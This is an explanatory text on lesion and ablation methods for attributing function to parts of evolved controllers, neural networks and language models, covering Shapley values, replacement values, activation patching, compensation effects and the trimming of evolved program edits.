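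Some solutions do not fit the scheme. For example, a network might work only if neurons A and B are both intact or C and D are both intact. A and B together succeed where A and C fail, so B must have a larger contribution than C. But C and D together succeed where B and D fail, so C must have a larger contribution than B. No set of contributions satisfies both conditions. Each neuron still has a Shapley value, which is 25.

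Ruppin's group first developed the fitting approach further in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003), which presented it as *functional contribution analysis* and tested it thoroughly on evolved controllers. Its predictions of the effects of multiple lesions were significantly better than predictions based on single lesions. The group also applied the method to individual connections to find the network's backbone.

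A year later Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, replaced the fitted contributions with Shapley values because these follow from stated principles and give each part exactly one value. They called the method *multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis* (MSA). Keinan, Kaufman and Sachs (2004), in *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis*, applied MSA to spatial attention in cats, using lesions and temporary deactivation of brain regions.

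Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, trained a predictor on the combinations that had been tested, used it to fill in the untested ones, and computed Shapley values from the completed table. For five yeast genes involved in DNA repair, they had results for 21 of the 32 possible knockouts. The predictor explained 79.6% of the variance in experiments held out one at a time. Kaufman and colleagues argue that the Shapley values are more accurate than the individual predictions because errors tend to cancel in the averaging. This holds if the predictor errs equally in both directions, which is hard to check with 21 data points.

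They also produced a second description that keeps the combinations. With each gene equal to 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, the repair performance is roughly

RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3·RAD24 + 0.15 REV3·ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24·ELG1)

The formula shows that nothing works without RAD18 and that each of the other three genes helps somewhat without the other two. A list of Shapley values would show neither fact. The formula omits the fifth gene, CTF18, because its 4% contribution is spread over many small terms. The same kind of formula for the maze robot is 100 × wheel × (left + right − left·right), where the subtracted term accounts for the overlap between the two sensors.

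The formula has up to 2^n terms, so it stays readable only for a handful of parts.

### Estimating Shapley values from a sample of orderings

Larger solutions have too many combinations of parts to test them all. A network with 51 connections has more than 2 × 10^15 combinations. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced versions of multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA) that do not require measuring performance under every combination, and demonstrated them on foraging controllers with up to 100 neural elements.

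The standard shortcut is to sample orderings at random:

1. Shuffle the parts into a random order.
2. Disable all of them, then restore them one at a time in that order, measuring the score after each step.
3. Credit each part with the change in score when it came back.
4. Repeat with new random orders, and average each part's credits.

A single ordering of n parts takes about n measurements and gives one credit for every part. Averaging a part's credits over random orderings gives an unbiased estimate, with a standard error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orderings. For the two interchangeable parts, each ordering credits A with either 0 or 100, so the standard deviation is 50. The standard error is 5 points after 100 orderings and about 1.6 after 1,000. Noise in the scores adds to this error.

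### A neuron that seemed useless

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared the two approaches on their evolved Space Invaders network. With 19 neurons and 51 working connections, it was small enough for them to lesion every part, singly and in many combinations. Evolution had left seven switched-off connections, which they deleted before lesioning. They had run the evolutionary search 32 times and kept the network with the highest score, 1,300 points. That score was probably lucky, because the network averaged only 337 over many games, though this was still well above random play and the two control networks.

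The researchers lesioned a connection by stopping it from passing on its signal, and a neuron by doing this to all its connections. Lesioning single neurons suggested that two input neurons, −1 and −9, were important (input neurons have negative numbers). The researchers then lesioned single connections to test whether these neurons mattered because of particular outgoing connections or as wholes. They found important outgoing connections from −1 to 4 and from −9 to 2. But the most damaging lesion of all was to a connection from neuron 0 to itself. Neuron 0 had looked useless, because lesioning it disabled 11 connections, including that one, and hardly affected the score.

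Cutting one connection of neuron 0 ruined the network's play, but cutting all eleven of its connections did no harm. The measurements were sound, and no ranking of neurons based on single lesions could have predicted both results.

Multiple lesions gave a different ranking. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orderings of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections. This required about 70,000 distinct combinations of lesions, each tested in 16 games. They checked that sampling more orderings gave consistent values, but warned that other systems may need larger samples. Neuron 0 was now the most influential neuron, and its self-connection was the most influential connection. Neuron −4 had a large negative value, meaning that on average the network did better without it. They traced this to the connection from −4 to 0, although lesioning that connection alone had changed nothing. When they repeated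 the analysis on the network fed with noise, no connection had a sizeable value, as expected.

Shapley values are easy to interpret because they divide the score among the network's parts. Fakhar and Hilgetag give the example of a part with a value of 80, which accounts for about a quarter of the 337 points. These shares are approximate because the values add up to the difference between the intact network's score and its score with every part disabled, and a fully disabled network that keeps repeating one action may still score some points.

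They also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons. They recorded the activity of all the neurons, computed the correlation for each pair, and added up the changes. The lesions that changed these correlations most also lowered the score most, but the size of the change had no relation to the Shapley values. The agreement with the score is not independent evidence for the single-lesion ranking, because both measures came from the same single lesions.

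### How a second lesion restored play

In Space Invaders the player moves along the bottom of the screen, dodging shots and firing at aliens. Each of the network's six output neurons stands for one action, and the network takes the action whose neuron is most active. Neuron 0 stands for doing nothing. It receives a strong signal from input −4, but in the intact network its self-connection is inhibitory, so the more active it becomes, the more it inhibits itself. Other neurons can then become the most active, most often neuron 4, which input −1 drives.

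Inputs −1 and −4 tend to move in opposite directions. With the self-connection cut, nothing restrains neuron 0, so when input −1 weakens, input −4 pushes neuron 0 above neuron 4. The player then stands still and gets shot. In one game shown in the paper, the intact network scored 670, and cutting the self-connection reduced the score drastically.

If the connection from −4 to 0 is also missing, nothing pushes neuron 0 up and the player moves again. This is the paradoxical lesion effect, also called the Sprague effect after experiments on cats in the 1960s. Silencing neuron 0 did no harm for the same reason, since it removed the brake and the push together. Similarly, one theory of the effect in brains is that a lesion frees a competing region from inhibition, and a second lesion to that region restores the balance. Fakhar and Hilgetag show that such an effect can arise from the wiring alone,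 since their network could not learn or adapt after damage.

The table below uses invented numbers to show what the Shapley values detect in a pair of parts when the rest of the solution is intact. In the last row, A is the connection from −4 to 0 and B is the self-connection.

| Relation between A and B | Neither works | Only A | Only B | Both | Value of A | Value of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
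| Either one is enough | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | −100 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | +100 |
| B cancels harm done by A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | −50 | 50 | +100 |

In the last row, lesioning A alone would cause a loss of 0, and lesioning B alone would cause a loss of 100. The values of −50 and 50 add up to 0 because the solution would do equally well with both parts removed. Fakhar and Hilgetag make the same point about their network, in which evolution could have removed the harmful input but instead added a brake to cancel it.

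The last column needs a further calculation, because a Shapley value belongs to one part and the effect belongs to a pair. Kaufman and colleagues define the interaction between parts i and j as

I_ij = γ_(ij) − γ_i (with j disabled) − γ_j (with i disabled)

where γ_(ij) is the Shapley value of the two parts treated as a single part. A negative interaction means that they overlap. A positive one means that together they contribute more than the sum of what each contributes without the other. The calculation separates the first two rows of the table, which had identical Shapley values. It does not separate the second row from the third. For that, the experimenter has to look at what A does when B is disabled: in the second row it does nothing, and in the third it costs 100 points.

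Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated the interaction for every pair of connections, using 100 orderings instead of 1,000 to save time. The self-connection and the connection from −4 to 0 stood out with a strong positive interaction. They found more paradoxical effects among the other large interactions, but the number depends on their cut-off of two standard deviations from the mean, which they acknowledge is arbitrary. The result for the leading pair does not depend on the cut-off, and the recordings of neural activity support it.

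Someone who suspects a paradoxical effect can look for it with fewer experiments by keeping the damaging lesion and cutting each of the other connections in turn. In this network that takes 50 more experiments, one of which would have restored the player's performance. Redundancy is harder to find this way, because when three parts are interchangeable, removing any one or two of them leaves performance unchanged.

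The mechanism explains the values of the two connections better than it explains the value of neuron 0 itself. Lesioning the neuron always removes both the brake and the push, so by this account it should make little difference in any combination. Yet neuron 0 had the highest value of any neuron. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute this to its self-connection, but its value probably comes in part from heavily damaged networks in which neuron 0 affects play in some other way. A Shapley value averages over all degrees of damage, including combinations that will never occur in use, so a part can rank first even if removing it alone from the intact solution hardly affects performance.

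### Networks with thousands of parts or more

Trained networks are far larger than evolved controllers, but the sampling method still works on them if the parts are large enough to keep their number manageable. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied it to the filters of image classifiers, small units that each respond to one kind of visual pattern. Removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values from Inception-v3, a widely used classifier, practically destroyed its accuracy. They also introduced a sampling scheme that finds the highest-valued filters orders of magnitude faster than earlier approximations. They used the values to find filters responsible for biased predictions in facial recognition, and suggested removing such filters as a quick repair.

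Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to small classifiers and then to a language model. They first trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with and without regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In networks with 200 hidden neurons, they removed the 40 neurons with the highest contributions. The regularised networks fell to chance level and the unregularised ones to about 50% accuracy. When they instead removed the other 160 neurons, the regularised networks performed as before and the unregularised ones got slightly worse. Regularisation had concentrated the computation in a few neurons, so networks trained without it coped better with losing their highest-contributing neurons.

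The same study also compared each neuron's contribution with the average size of its weights, which many researchers take as a sign of importance and which takes much less computation to measure. In unregularised networks with about as many neurons as the task needs, around 50, the two had almost no correlation, so weight size can't replace lesioning in these compact networks. The correlation was higher in larger networks and in regularised ones.

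The language model was Mixtral 8x7B, which has 32 layers with eight "experts" in each. An expert is a block of the network, and a router chooses two of the eight to process each token, a word or piece of a word. Dixit and colleagues measured how much each of the 256 experts contributed to arithmetic, to identifying the language of a sentence and to naming capital cities. They sampled 1,000 orderings, which took almost nine days on one GPU. Experts in the early layers contributed to all the tasks alike, while those in later layers tended to specialise in one kind of task. One expert in an early layer mattered most. Removing it cut average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made no significant difference.

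They then checked the ranking on a task they had not used to compute it, a set of school maths problems on which the intact model got about 65% right. Removing experts in order of their contribution to arithmetic gave these results:

| Experts removed | Effect on the maths problems |
|---|---|
| The lowest-ranked one | Slightly better than the intact model |
| The five lowest-ranked | Accuracy down by 4% on average |
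| The 70 lowest-ranked | Accuracy down by 14% |
| One of the highest-ranked | About as large a drop as for the 70 lowest |
| The 40 highest-ranked | No correct answers |

The ranking therefore carries over to related problems, at least at the extremes, though it is less reliable at the bottom. The drop after removing five experts suggests that some with low values still contribute, and 1,000 orderings of 256 parts may not be enough to rank small contributions correctly. The model also kept most of its accuracy after losing more than a quarter of its experts. Dixit and colleagues suggest that experts duplicate one another's work or that the remaining ones take over the work of those removed. In large networks, later layers can also compensate for a part removed from an earlier layer.

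The performance P can be an image instead of a single number. Dixit and colleagues also trained a network of 1,987 filters to generate pictures of faces, and used the pictures as P. Each difference P(S with i added) − P(S) is then an image. The average of these images, which they call a *Shapley mode*, shows how much filter i adds to each pixel. Filters in the first layers affected large facial features, and those in later layers affected edges and textures. The three filters in the last layer produced the red, green and blue of the image.

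Dixit and colleagues grouped filters with similar contributions and removed whole groups. Without the group for brown hair, the people in the pictures became blond, and without the group for teeth, they smiled with closed lips. When the groups for eyes and teeth were removed together, a strange dark shape appeared around the eyes. The network's weights were fixed, so although Dixit and colleagues describe it as adapting to the loss, the output was only what the remaining filters produced. Whether the result looked like a face depended on whether a plausible face can lack the removed feature, as one with a closed mouth lacks visible teeth.

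### What a contribution score leaves out

A contribution score ranks parts but does not show what they compute. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that they can identify which of the language model's experts matter for arithmetic, but not which parameters inside an expert make it good at arithmetic. The lesions of the simulated microprocessor had the same limit.

In the Space Invaders network, the Shapley values singled out two of the 51 connections. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to read the wiring diagram and record activity during play with neuron 0's self-connection cut to learn that the neuron stood for doing nothing, that its self-connection acted as a brake, and that two inputs moved in opposite directions. They describe the Shapley values as a first step that shows which elements to focus on.

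The scores also depend on how the experimenter divides the solution into parts. Silencing whole neurons cannot separate the brake from the push, because silencing neuron 0 removes both, but cutting a single connection removes the brake alone. It is useful to run the analysis at both levels and look closely wherever the results disagree.

Single lesions remain useful for testing a specific idea, and Fakhar and Hilgetag recommend them for that purpose rather than for mapping functions to parts. For example, if the self-connection is needed only to hold back the signal from −4, then once it has been removed, cutting the connection from −4 to 0 as well should bring the score back to normal. If the player still stood still after the second cut, the explanation would be wrong, no matter how high the two connections ranked.

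## What to put in place of a removed part

A running network always computes with some value, so removing a part means choosing a *replacement value*, and the measured loss depends on the choice. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut a connection in their Space Invaders network, the receiving neuron still summed its inputs, with a zero in place of the missing signal. Ghorbani and Zou removed filters from image classifiers and substituted each filter's average output. Thompson clamped chip cells at 0 or 1.

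Taping over the maze robot's light sensor, for example, makes it read zero, as it would in the dark, and darkness alone may confuse the robot. Disconnecting the sensor and feeding the network the sensor's average reading removes the same information without simulating darkness, because the network still gets a steady signal of ordinary daylight.

### Five replacement values

Let u(x) be the part's normal output on input x, and let F(x, a) be the solution's output on x when the experimenter sets the part's output to a. The intact solution's output is F(x, u(x)).

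| Replacement | What the solution computes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | F(x, 0) | What happens if the part goes silent? |
| Mean | F(x, average of u over many inputs) | What does the part add by varying from input to input? |
| Noise | F(x, u(x) + ε), with ε random | How accurately must the part's signal arrive? |
| Resampled | F(x, u(x′)), with x′ another input drawn at random | What happens if the part responds to the wrong input? |
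| Optimal constant | F(x, a*) | How well can the rest do with no information from the part? |

A removed part can be replaced with a constant a*, the value of a that minimises the average of L(F(x, a), F(x, u(x))) over all inputs x. Here u(x) is the part's normal output, F(x, a) is the system's output when the part's output is fixed at a, and L measures how far the altered output is from the intact one. In a neural network, the experimenter can start from the part's mean output and adjust it until the loss stops falling. For a chip cell with a one-bit output, the experimenter only has to try 0 and 1.

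Suppose a unit receives a signal s with 10 added. A second unit always outputs 10, which the first subtracts, so the first passes on (s + 10) − 10 = s. Replacing the second unit's output with zero makes every result 10 too high. Replacing it with its mean, its value on another input or the best constant changes nothing, because all three are 10. The second unit is necessary in the sense that something must supply the 10, but it carries no information about the input.

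Mean replacement can mislead too. Suppose a unit outputs 1 or −1 equally often, and the next unit squares that output, which always gives 1. The mean is 0, a value the unit never outputs, so both zero and mean replacement change the result to 0 and make the unit look important. Resampling the output or replacing it with the best constant, either 1 or −1, leaves the result at 1.

### Lost information and false information

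In the maze robot, a resampled reading from the left distance sensor may indicate a wall that isn't there and make the robot swerve. The measured loss then includes both the harm from the false reading and the harm from lacking a true one. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call these effects *spoofing* and *deletion*, and argue that an importance score should measure only deletion.

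The optimal constant, the fixed value that gives the lowest average loss, comes closest to removing a part's information without spoofing, which is misleading the rest of the network with the replacement value. If a replacement is drawn at random without regard to the input, its average loss is the average of the losses from each constant it might draw, and the best constant can't do worse than that. Since the best constant carries no information about the input, any extra loss from zero, mean or resampled replacement must come from spoofing.

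Li and Janson measured the size of this effect in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They removed attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. For the median part, the increase in loss with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the increase with zero, 33.0% of the increase with the mean and 17.7% of the increase with resampling. If replacing such a part with zero raised the loss by 9 points, spoofing would account for about 8 of them.

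These figures come from one task and one small model. The optimal constant need not be a value that the part naturally produces, so it can still put the network in an unusual state. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, since every possible value might convey some information to the network.

### Different replacements, different conclusions

Researchers often run the experiment in the opposite direction, corrupting the input and restoring one part of the model at a time. This method is called *activation patching*. The experimenter records the model's internal values on "The Eiffel Tower is in", runs the model on a corrupted version of the sentence, then repeats the corrupted run with one part set to its recorded value. If the model answers "Paris" again, that part carries information needed for the answer.

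Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a sentence about the Eiffel Tower: adding strong random noise to the numbers that represent the name, and replacing the name with "The Colosseum". Earlier work with noise had located factual knowledge in the early-middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda found the same clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise. When they swapped names, the peak hardly stood out, and the peak with noise was two to five times higher.

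On the sentences about Mary and John, noise and swapping picked out different heads. With noise, one head also appeared to harm the model's performance, although other evidence indicates that it helps. This head normally detects that a name has occurred twice, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared when the input was noisy. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise creates inputs unlike anything the model has processed. They recommend swapping, though they do not dismiss every result obtained with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping gave the sharper peak.

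The choice also affects tests of sufficient sets. Researchers who think they have found the subnetwork for a task replace everything outside it and check whether the rest still works. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, re-examined a subnetwork for the task with the two names. Its *faithfulness score* is

100 × (correct name's score − wrong name's score, subnetwork alone) / (the same difference, whole model)

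The scores compare how strongly the subnetwork and the whole model favour the right name, measured in *logits*, the raw numbers that a model assigns to each possible next word before converting them to probabilities. The subnetwork's original score was 87%, using mean replacement. Miller and colleagues changed the procedure in ways that look minor and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. Resampling gave lower scores than the mean. Replacing the signals on individual connections, instead of the whole output of each part, gave a median well over 100%, which means that the subnetwork favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the subnetwork failed on many sentences despite its 87% average.

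Miller and colleagues then studied a tiny network compiled from a written program, so its workings were known. At each position in a text, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position numbers, which are the same for every text, much like the unit that always outputs 10. Zeroing that connection breaks the network, but resampling its values from another text changes nothing. Three automatic methods for finding subnetworks had seemed to fail on this network because researchers compared their results, obtained by resampling, with the correct answer for zeroing. When Miller and colleagues used the correct answer for resampling instead, and had two of the methods test individual connections, all three methods matched it perfectly.

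### States the network never enters

Resampling inserts values that the part does produce, but they may never occur in combination with the values elsewhere in the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a geometric example. Suppose the outputs of two neurons, plotted against each other, always fall within a circle of radius r centred at the origin. One input gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's value from the second gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre. The same problem arises for any region except a box aligned with the axes.

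Grant and colleagues checked three widely used ways of altering a network's internal values and found that all three produced states outside the natural range. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid, since most conclusions still hold if the unusual part of the state has no effect on later layers. Conclusions become unreliable when the unusual part activates a *hidden pathway*, meaning units that are inactive in normal use but affect the output once the experimenter has changed something upstream.

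They built a small network to show how this can happen. It classifies a state as A if the outputs of three units add up to a positive number, and as B otherwise. When the experimenter adds the average difference between the A states and the B states to a B state, the network's answer changes to A, which seems to confirm that the network uses this difference to classify states. But for one of the two B states, the whole positive total comes from the third unit, which stays at zero for every natural state of either class. The experimenter predicted the answer correctly, but the intervention produced it through a mechanism the network doesn't use on natural states.

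Later work offers ways to catch such cases. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each part's normal values and flags any replacement more than 2 units from the centre, where distance is scaled by how much the values usually vary and vary together. A fixed limit of 2 is doubtful for parts with hundreds of outputs, because these distances grow with the number of outputs and many natural values would exceed the limit. Setting the limit from natural values left out of the fit would be safer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares altered values with natural ones. The altered values were 0.91 to 1.10 times as large as the originals, and natural values at the same positions differed from one another by about as much (0.90 to 1.11).

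A detector also needs testing on cases with known answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates such cases by planting extra pathways in a real pretrained model. The pathways do nothing on the ordinary test sentences, so the experimenters know which interventions activate them. Grant and colleagues had no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones, and advise reporting the size of the departure and repeating the test in several contexts.

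### When later layers make up the loss

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, the measured loss can understate what a part does, because later parts may respond to the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's contribution to the logit of the model's top answer in two ways. The *direct effect* is what the layer's output adds when later layers stay as they were. The *total effect* is the change in that logit after resampling the layer's output and letting later layers respond.

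For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since damage should spread. When the researchers removed an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. At that rate, a layer that adds 10 logits directly would appear to add only 3. The direct effect best predicted the later layers' response at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance.

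Some researchers had suggested that networks can cope with losing components because of dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network learns to work without them. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout. They conjecture that training itself may sometimes break components, which would favor robustness.

Part of this apparent repair may also happen in the intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added, even when nothing is missing. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they cancelled the output, the next layer in many cases pushed in the direction of the missing signal. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states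 it does not normally enter, and that the second response may have a separate cause. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further and argues that apparent repair comes from counterweights already active in the intact model. If a part pushes one way and a counterweight pushes back, removing the part leaves the counterweight with nothing to oppose.

Both processes seem to occur. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) zeroed ten attention heads of GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of compensation. Other components that increased their contribution supplied 0.51 of this. The rest came from components that stopped suppressing the answer and from a final rescaling step. The paper also found compensation when the heads kept running with their weights rounded to 4 bits, so zeroing isn't the only change that triggers it.

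An experimenter can allow for compensation by reporting the direct and total effects side by side. The direct effect alone isn't enough, because early layers work almost entirely through later ones. Another option is to remove the main parts first and then look for the substitutes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a test of this on eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Each method ranked the heads, and its score is the chance that a random backup ranks above a random other head, so guessing scores 0.5. Single lesions of the intact model scored 0.60, and lesions made after removing the three main heads scored 0.94.

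### Masked inputs

Removing parts of an input raises the same problems. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), a model estimated from ultrasound videos what share of its blood the heart pumps out at each beat. Masking the heart's main chamber in only the 2 of 32 frames that an expert had marked moved the estimate by 0.0173, compared with 0.0182 for masking an unrelated region, which suggested that the model ignored the chamber. Masking the chamber in every frame reversed that conclusion, because the other 30 frames had given the model enough information about it.

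A mask also adds something to the picture. To an image classifier, a black rectangle is a dark object, and the classifier may change its answer because of the rectangle rather than what it covers. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) named this *missingness bias* and showed that it interferes with finding a model's faults. The bias also affects the blind tests that replace a whole picture with grey.

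Even a natural-looking replacement affects the result. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes forecasts of a simple chaotic system whose states trace out two lobes. The researchers explained each forecast by comparing it with the forecast from a baseline state, and the paper notes that "changing the baseline changes the question being answered". With the average state as the baseline, the inputs mattered about equally in both lobes. With a baseline at the edge of the left lobe, the inputs seemed to matter very little near that edge and increasingly more towards the right.

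There are several ways to reduce the bias in a finished model. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes an image as a list of patches, so the experimenter can leave patches off the list instead of blacking them out. *F-Fidelity* (2024) recommends removing small random portions so that the input stays close to normal. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and corrects its output scores z to Wz + b, choosing W and b so that predictions on masked inputs match those on complete ones. With ten categories, this requires fitting only 110 numbers.

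### Retraining after removal

A more thorough remedy is to train a new model on masked inputs, so that the mask is familiar to it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this as *ROAR*, short for "remove and retrain", to test methods that rank pixels by importance:

1. Rank the pixels of every image with the method under test.
2. Mask the top-ranked share, say 30%, in every image.
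3. Train a new model on the masked images and measure its accuracy. Repeat this five times, since training runs vary.
4. Do the same with 30% of pixels masked at random. A good ranking should cause a much larger drop.

ROAR is a retraining ablation, so it tests whether a new model can do without the masked pixels, not whether the original model relied on them. The two can differ greatly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to a set of small photographs. With three of the ranking methods, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were masked. The original model may well have used some of the masked pixels, since a new model can learn to use redundant ones instead.

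ROAR can also favour a ranking for the wrong reason. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias linked to how blurry the rankings are. In the experiment on small photographs, smoothing one method's map raised its score to the level of the best methods. The shape of the mask can also leak information. If a ranking method masks exactly the pixels of a bird, the new model can learn to recognise the bird from the outline of the hole.

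Retraining takes a lot of compute, since comparing three ranking methods at five levels of masking, with five repeats, requires 75 training runs. In reviewing earlier work, *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a compromise that needs less compute, training one model with random pixels masked half the time and testing every ranking on it. The masks are then familiar to the model, but the results apply to that model and not the original.

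### Choosing a replacement and reporting two

The right replacement depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. To find out what happens if a sensor or cell fails in use, the experimenter should put in the value the broken part would give, often zero. To find out whether a part carries information the solution uses, the optimal constant is best, and the mean is a substitute that takes less computation. To study one distinction, such as which of two names comes next, the experimenter should take the replacement from an input that differs only in that respect.

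Every result should come with at least two replacement values, because disagreement between them is informative:

| Large loss with | Little loss with | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Mean | The part supplies a steady level and little else |
| Mean | Resampled | The average is a value the part never produces |
| Resampled | Optimal constant | Signals from other inputs misled the rest of the solution |

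Later layers may compensate more for one replacement than for another, which can confound all three comparisons. The report should therefore state which inputs the mean or resampled values came from, how far the altered states were from natural ones, and whether later parts were allowed to change in response.

Two replacement methods are more likely to agree on the ranking of parts than on the size of the loss. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of parts and tested it on factual recall. The first layer's MLP block ranked first with swapped, zero and mean replacement, but the size of the effects varied with the method. The claim that this block matters most for the task is therefore fairly safe, but any figure for how much it matters should be given with the replacement value.

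## Trimming evolved programs to the changes that matter

Many searches start from a working, human-written program and change it piece by piece. The finished solution is the original program plus a list of *edits*, such as a deleted line, a moved line or a swapped variable. The experimenter removes an edit by restoring the original code, so the replacement value is easy to choose. *Trimming* means removing every edit the program doesn't need, so that a person can read the rest.

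### Why evolved code carries inert changes

A search keeps many changes that do nothing, because they don't lower the score. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) could count such changes because they recorded every mutation. Their digital organisms were small programs that copied themselves, sometimes with errors, inside a simulated computer called Avida. Organisms that computed certain logic functions received more computing time and so copied themselves faster. EQU, the function with the largest reward, compares two 32-bit numbers and returns a 1 wherever their bits agree. In the population they examined most closely, 111 steps led from the ancestor to the first organism that could compute EQU. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it.

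One of the harmful mutations disabled a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, and the next mutation produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation in the organism that computed EQU, the organism lost that function. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In five of those 23, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, reversing it eliminated EQU. An edit's effect on fitness when it first appears therefore does not show whether the finished program needs it.

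Replacing each of the 60 instructions in the first organism to perform EQU, one at a time, with a null instruction that does nothing showed which ones EQU needed. The replacements kept the program's length the same, which matters because Avida gives longer programs more computing time. Replacing any one of 35 instructions destroyed EQU. Simpler functions also needed 22 of those 35, so EQU had evolved largely from instructions that were already in use.

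Across the 23 populations, the number of necessary instructions ranged from 17 to 43, with a median of 28. The lowest count is suspicious because the shortest program the researchers could write by hand for EQU has 19 instructions. They found that the evolved program with the count of 17 was partly redundant, so knocking out one instruction at a time missed some that had substitutes. They treat all the counts as minimum estimates.

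Lenski and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to a retraining ablation. They evolved ten populations in each of 36 environments that left one or two simpler functions unrewarded. EQU evolved at least once in every environment and in 124 of the 360 populations (34%), compared with 46% when every function was rewarded. No particular simpler function therefore had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve, even though the first EQU organism depended heavily on instructions that simpler functions used.

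### Removing one edit at a time

The basic trimming procedure is Thompson's clamping search applied to code:

1. Run the full evolved program on a set of test inputs several times, to learn how much its score varies.
2. Remove the edits one after another, and leave each one out only if the output is still correct and the score has not fallen by more than a set tolerance.
3. At the end of the list, start again, and stop after a pass that removes nothing.
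4. Measure the trimmed program on inputs that neither the search nor the trimming used.

The procedure includes step 3 because some edits can be removed only after others. Suppose one edit creates a variable and a second edit reads it but doesn't use the value. Removing the first edit crashes the program, so the procedure keeps it. Removing the second is harmless and makes the first removable too, but by then the procedure has already passed the first. Langdon (2020) used a search with several passes of this kind to minimise evolved changes to assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces.

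The order in which edits are removed can also determine which explanation the experimenter reaches. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds because it sorts the same list twice, and a search has made three edits. Edit A deletes the second sort. Edit B sets a flag after the first sort, and edit C skips the second sort if the flag is set. The program takes 6 seconds with A alone or with B and C together, but B or C alone doesn't change the running time.

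| Order of removal | What happens | Edits left |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A can go, because B and C still skip the sort. B and C must then stay. | B and C |
| B, C, A | B can go, because A still deletes the sort. C can go too. A must then stay. | A |

Both trimmed programs take 6 seconds, and removing any remaining edit from either would undo the gain. But a reader would attribute the gain to a flag in the first program and to a deleted line in the second. Four of the six trimming orders leave only edit A. Trimming in several random orders would reveal both sets of edits, and the smaller set is usually easier to understand.

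### Removing edits in groups

Removing edits one at a time is slow when the list is long, and it fails when two edits must be removed together. If one edit converts a distance from metres to feet and another converts it back, removing either one alone makes the output wrong, but removing both does not change it. Neural networks can contain the same kind of pair, which produces the paradoxical lesion effect.

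*Delta debugging* removes edits in groups. The computer scientist Andreas Zeller developed it in the late 1990s to find which of many changes had made a program fail. For trimming, it works like this:

1. Split the list of edits into two halves and try removing each half. If the program does as well without one of them, discard that half and start again with the other.
2. If neither half can go, split the list into quarters and try removing each quarter. Then try eighths, and so on.
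3. Stop when the groups are single edits and none of them can go.

If only one of 1,024 edits matters, repeatedly halving the list finds it in ten rounds of at most two tests each, so at most 20 tests instead of 1,024. The saving shrinks when the edits that matter are scattered through the list, because almost every large group then contains one. In the worst case, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of edits, and testing the edits one by one is faster.

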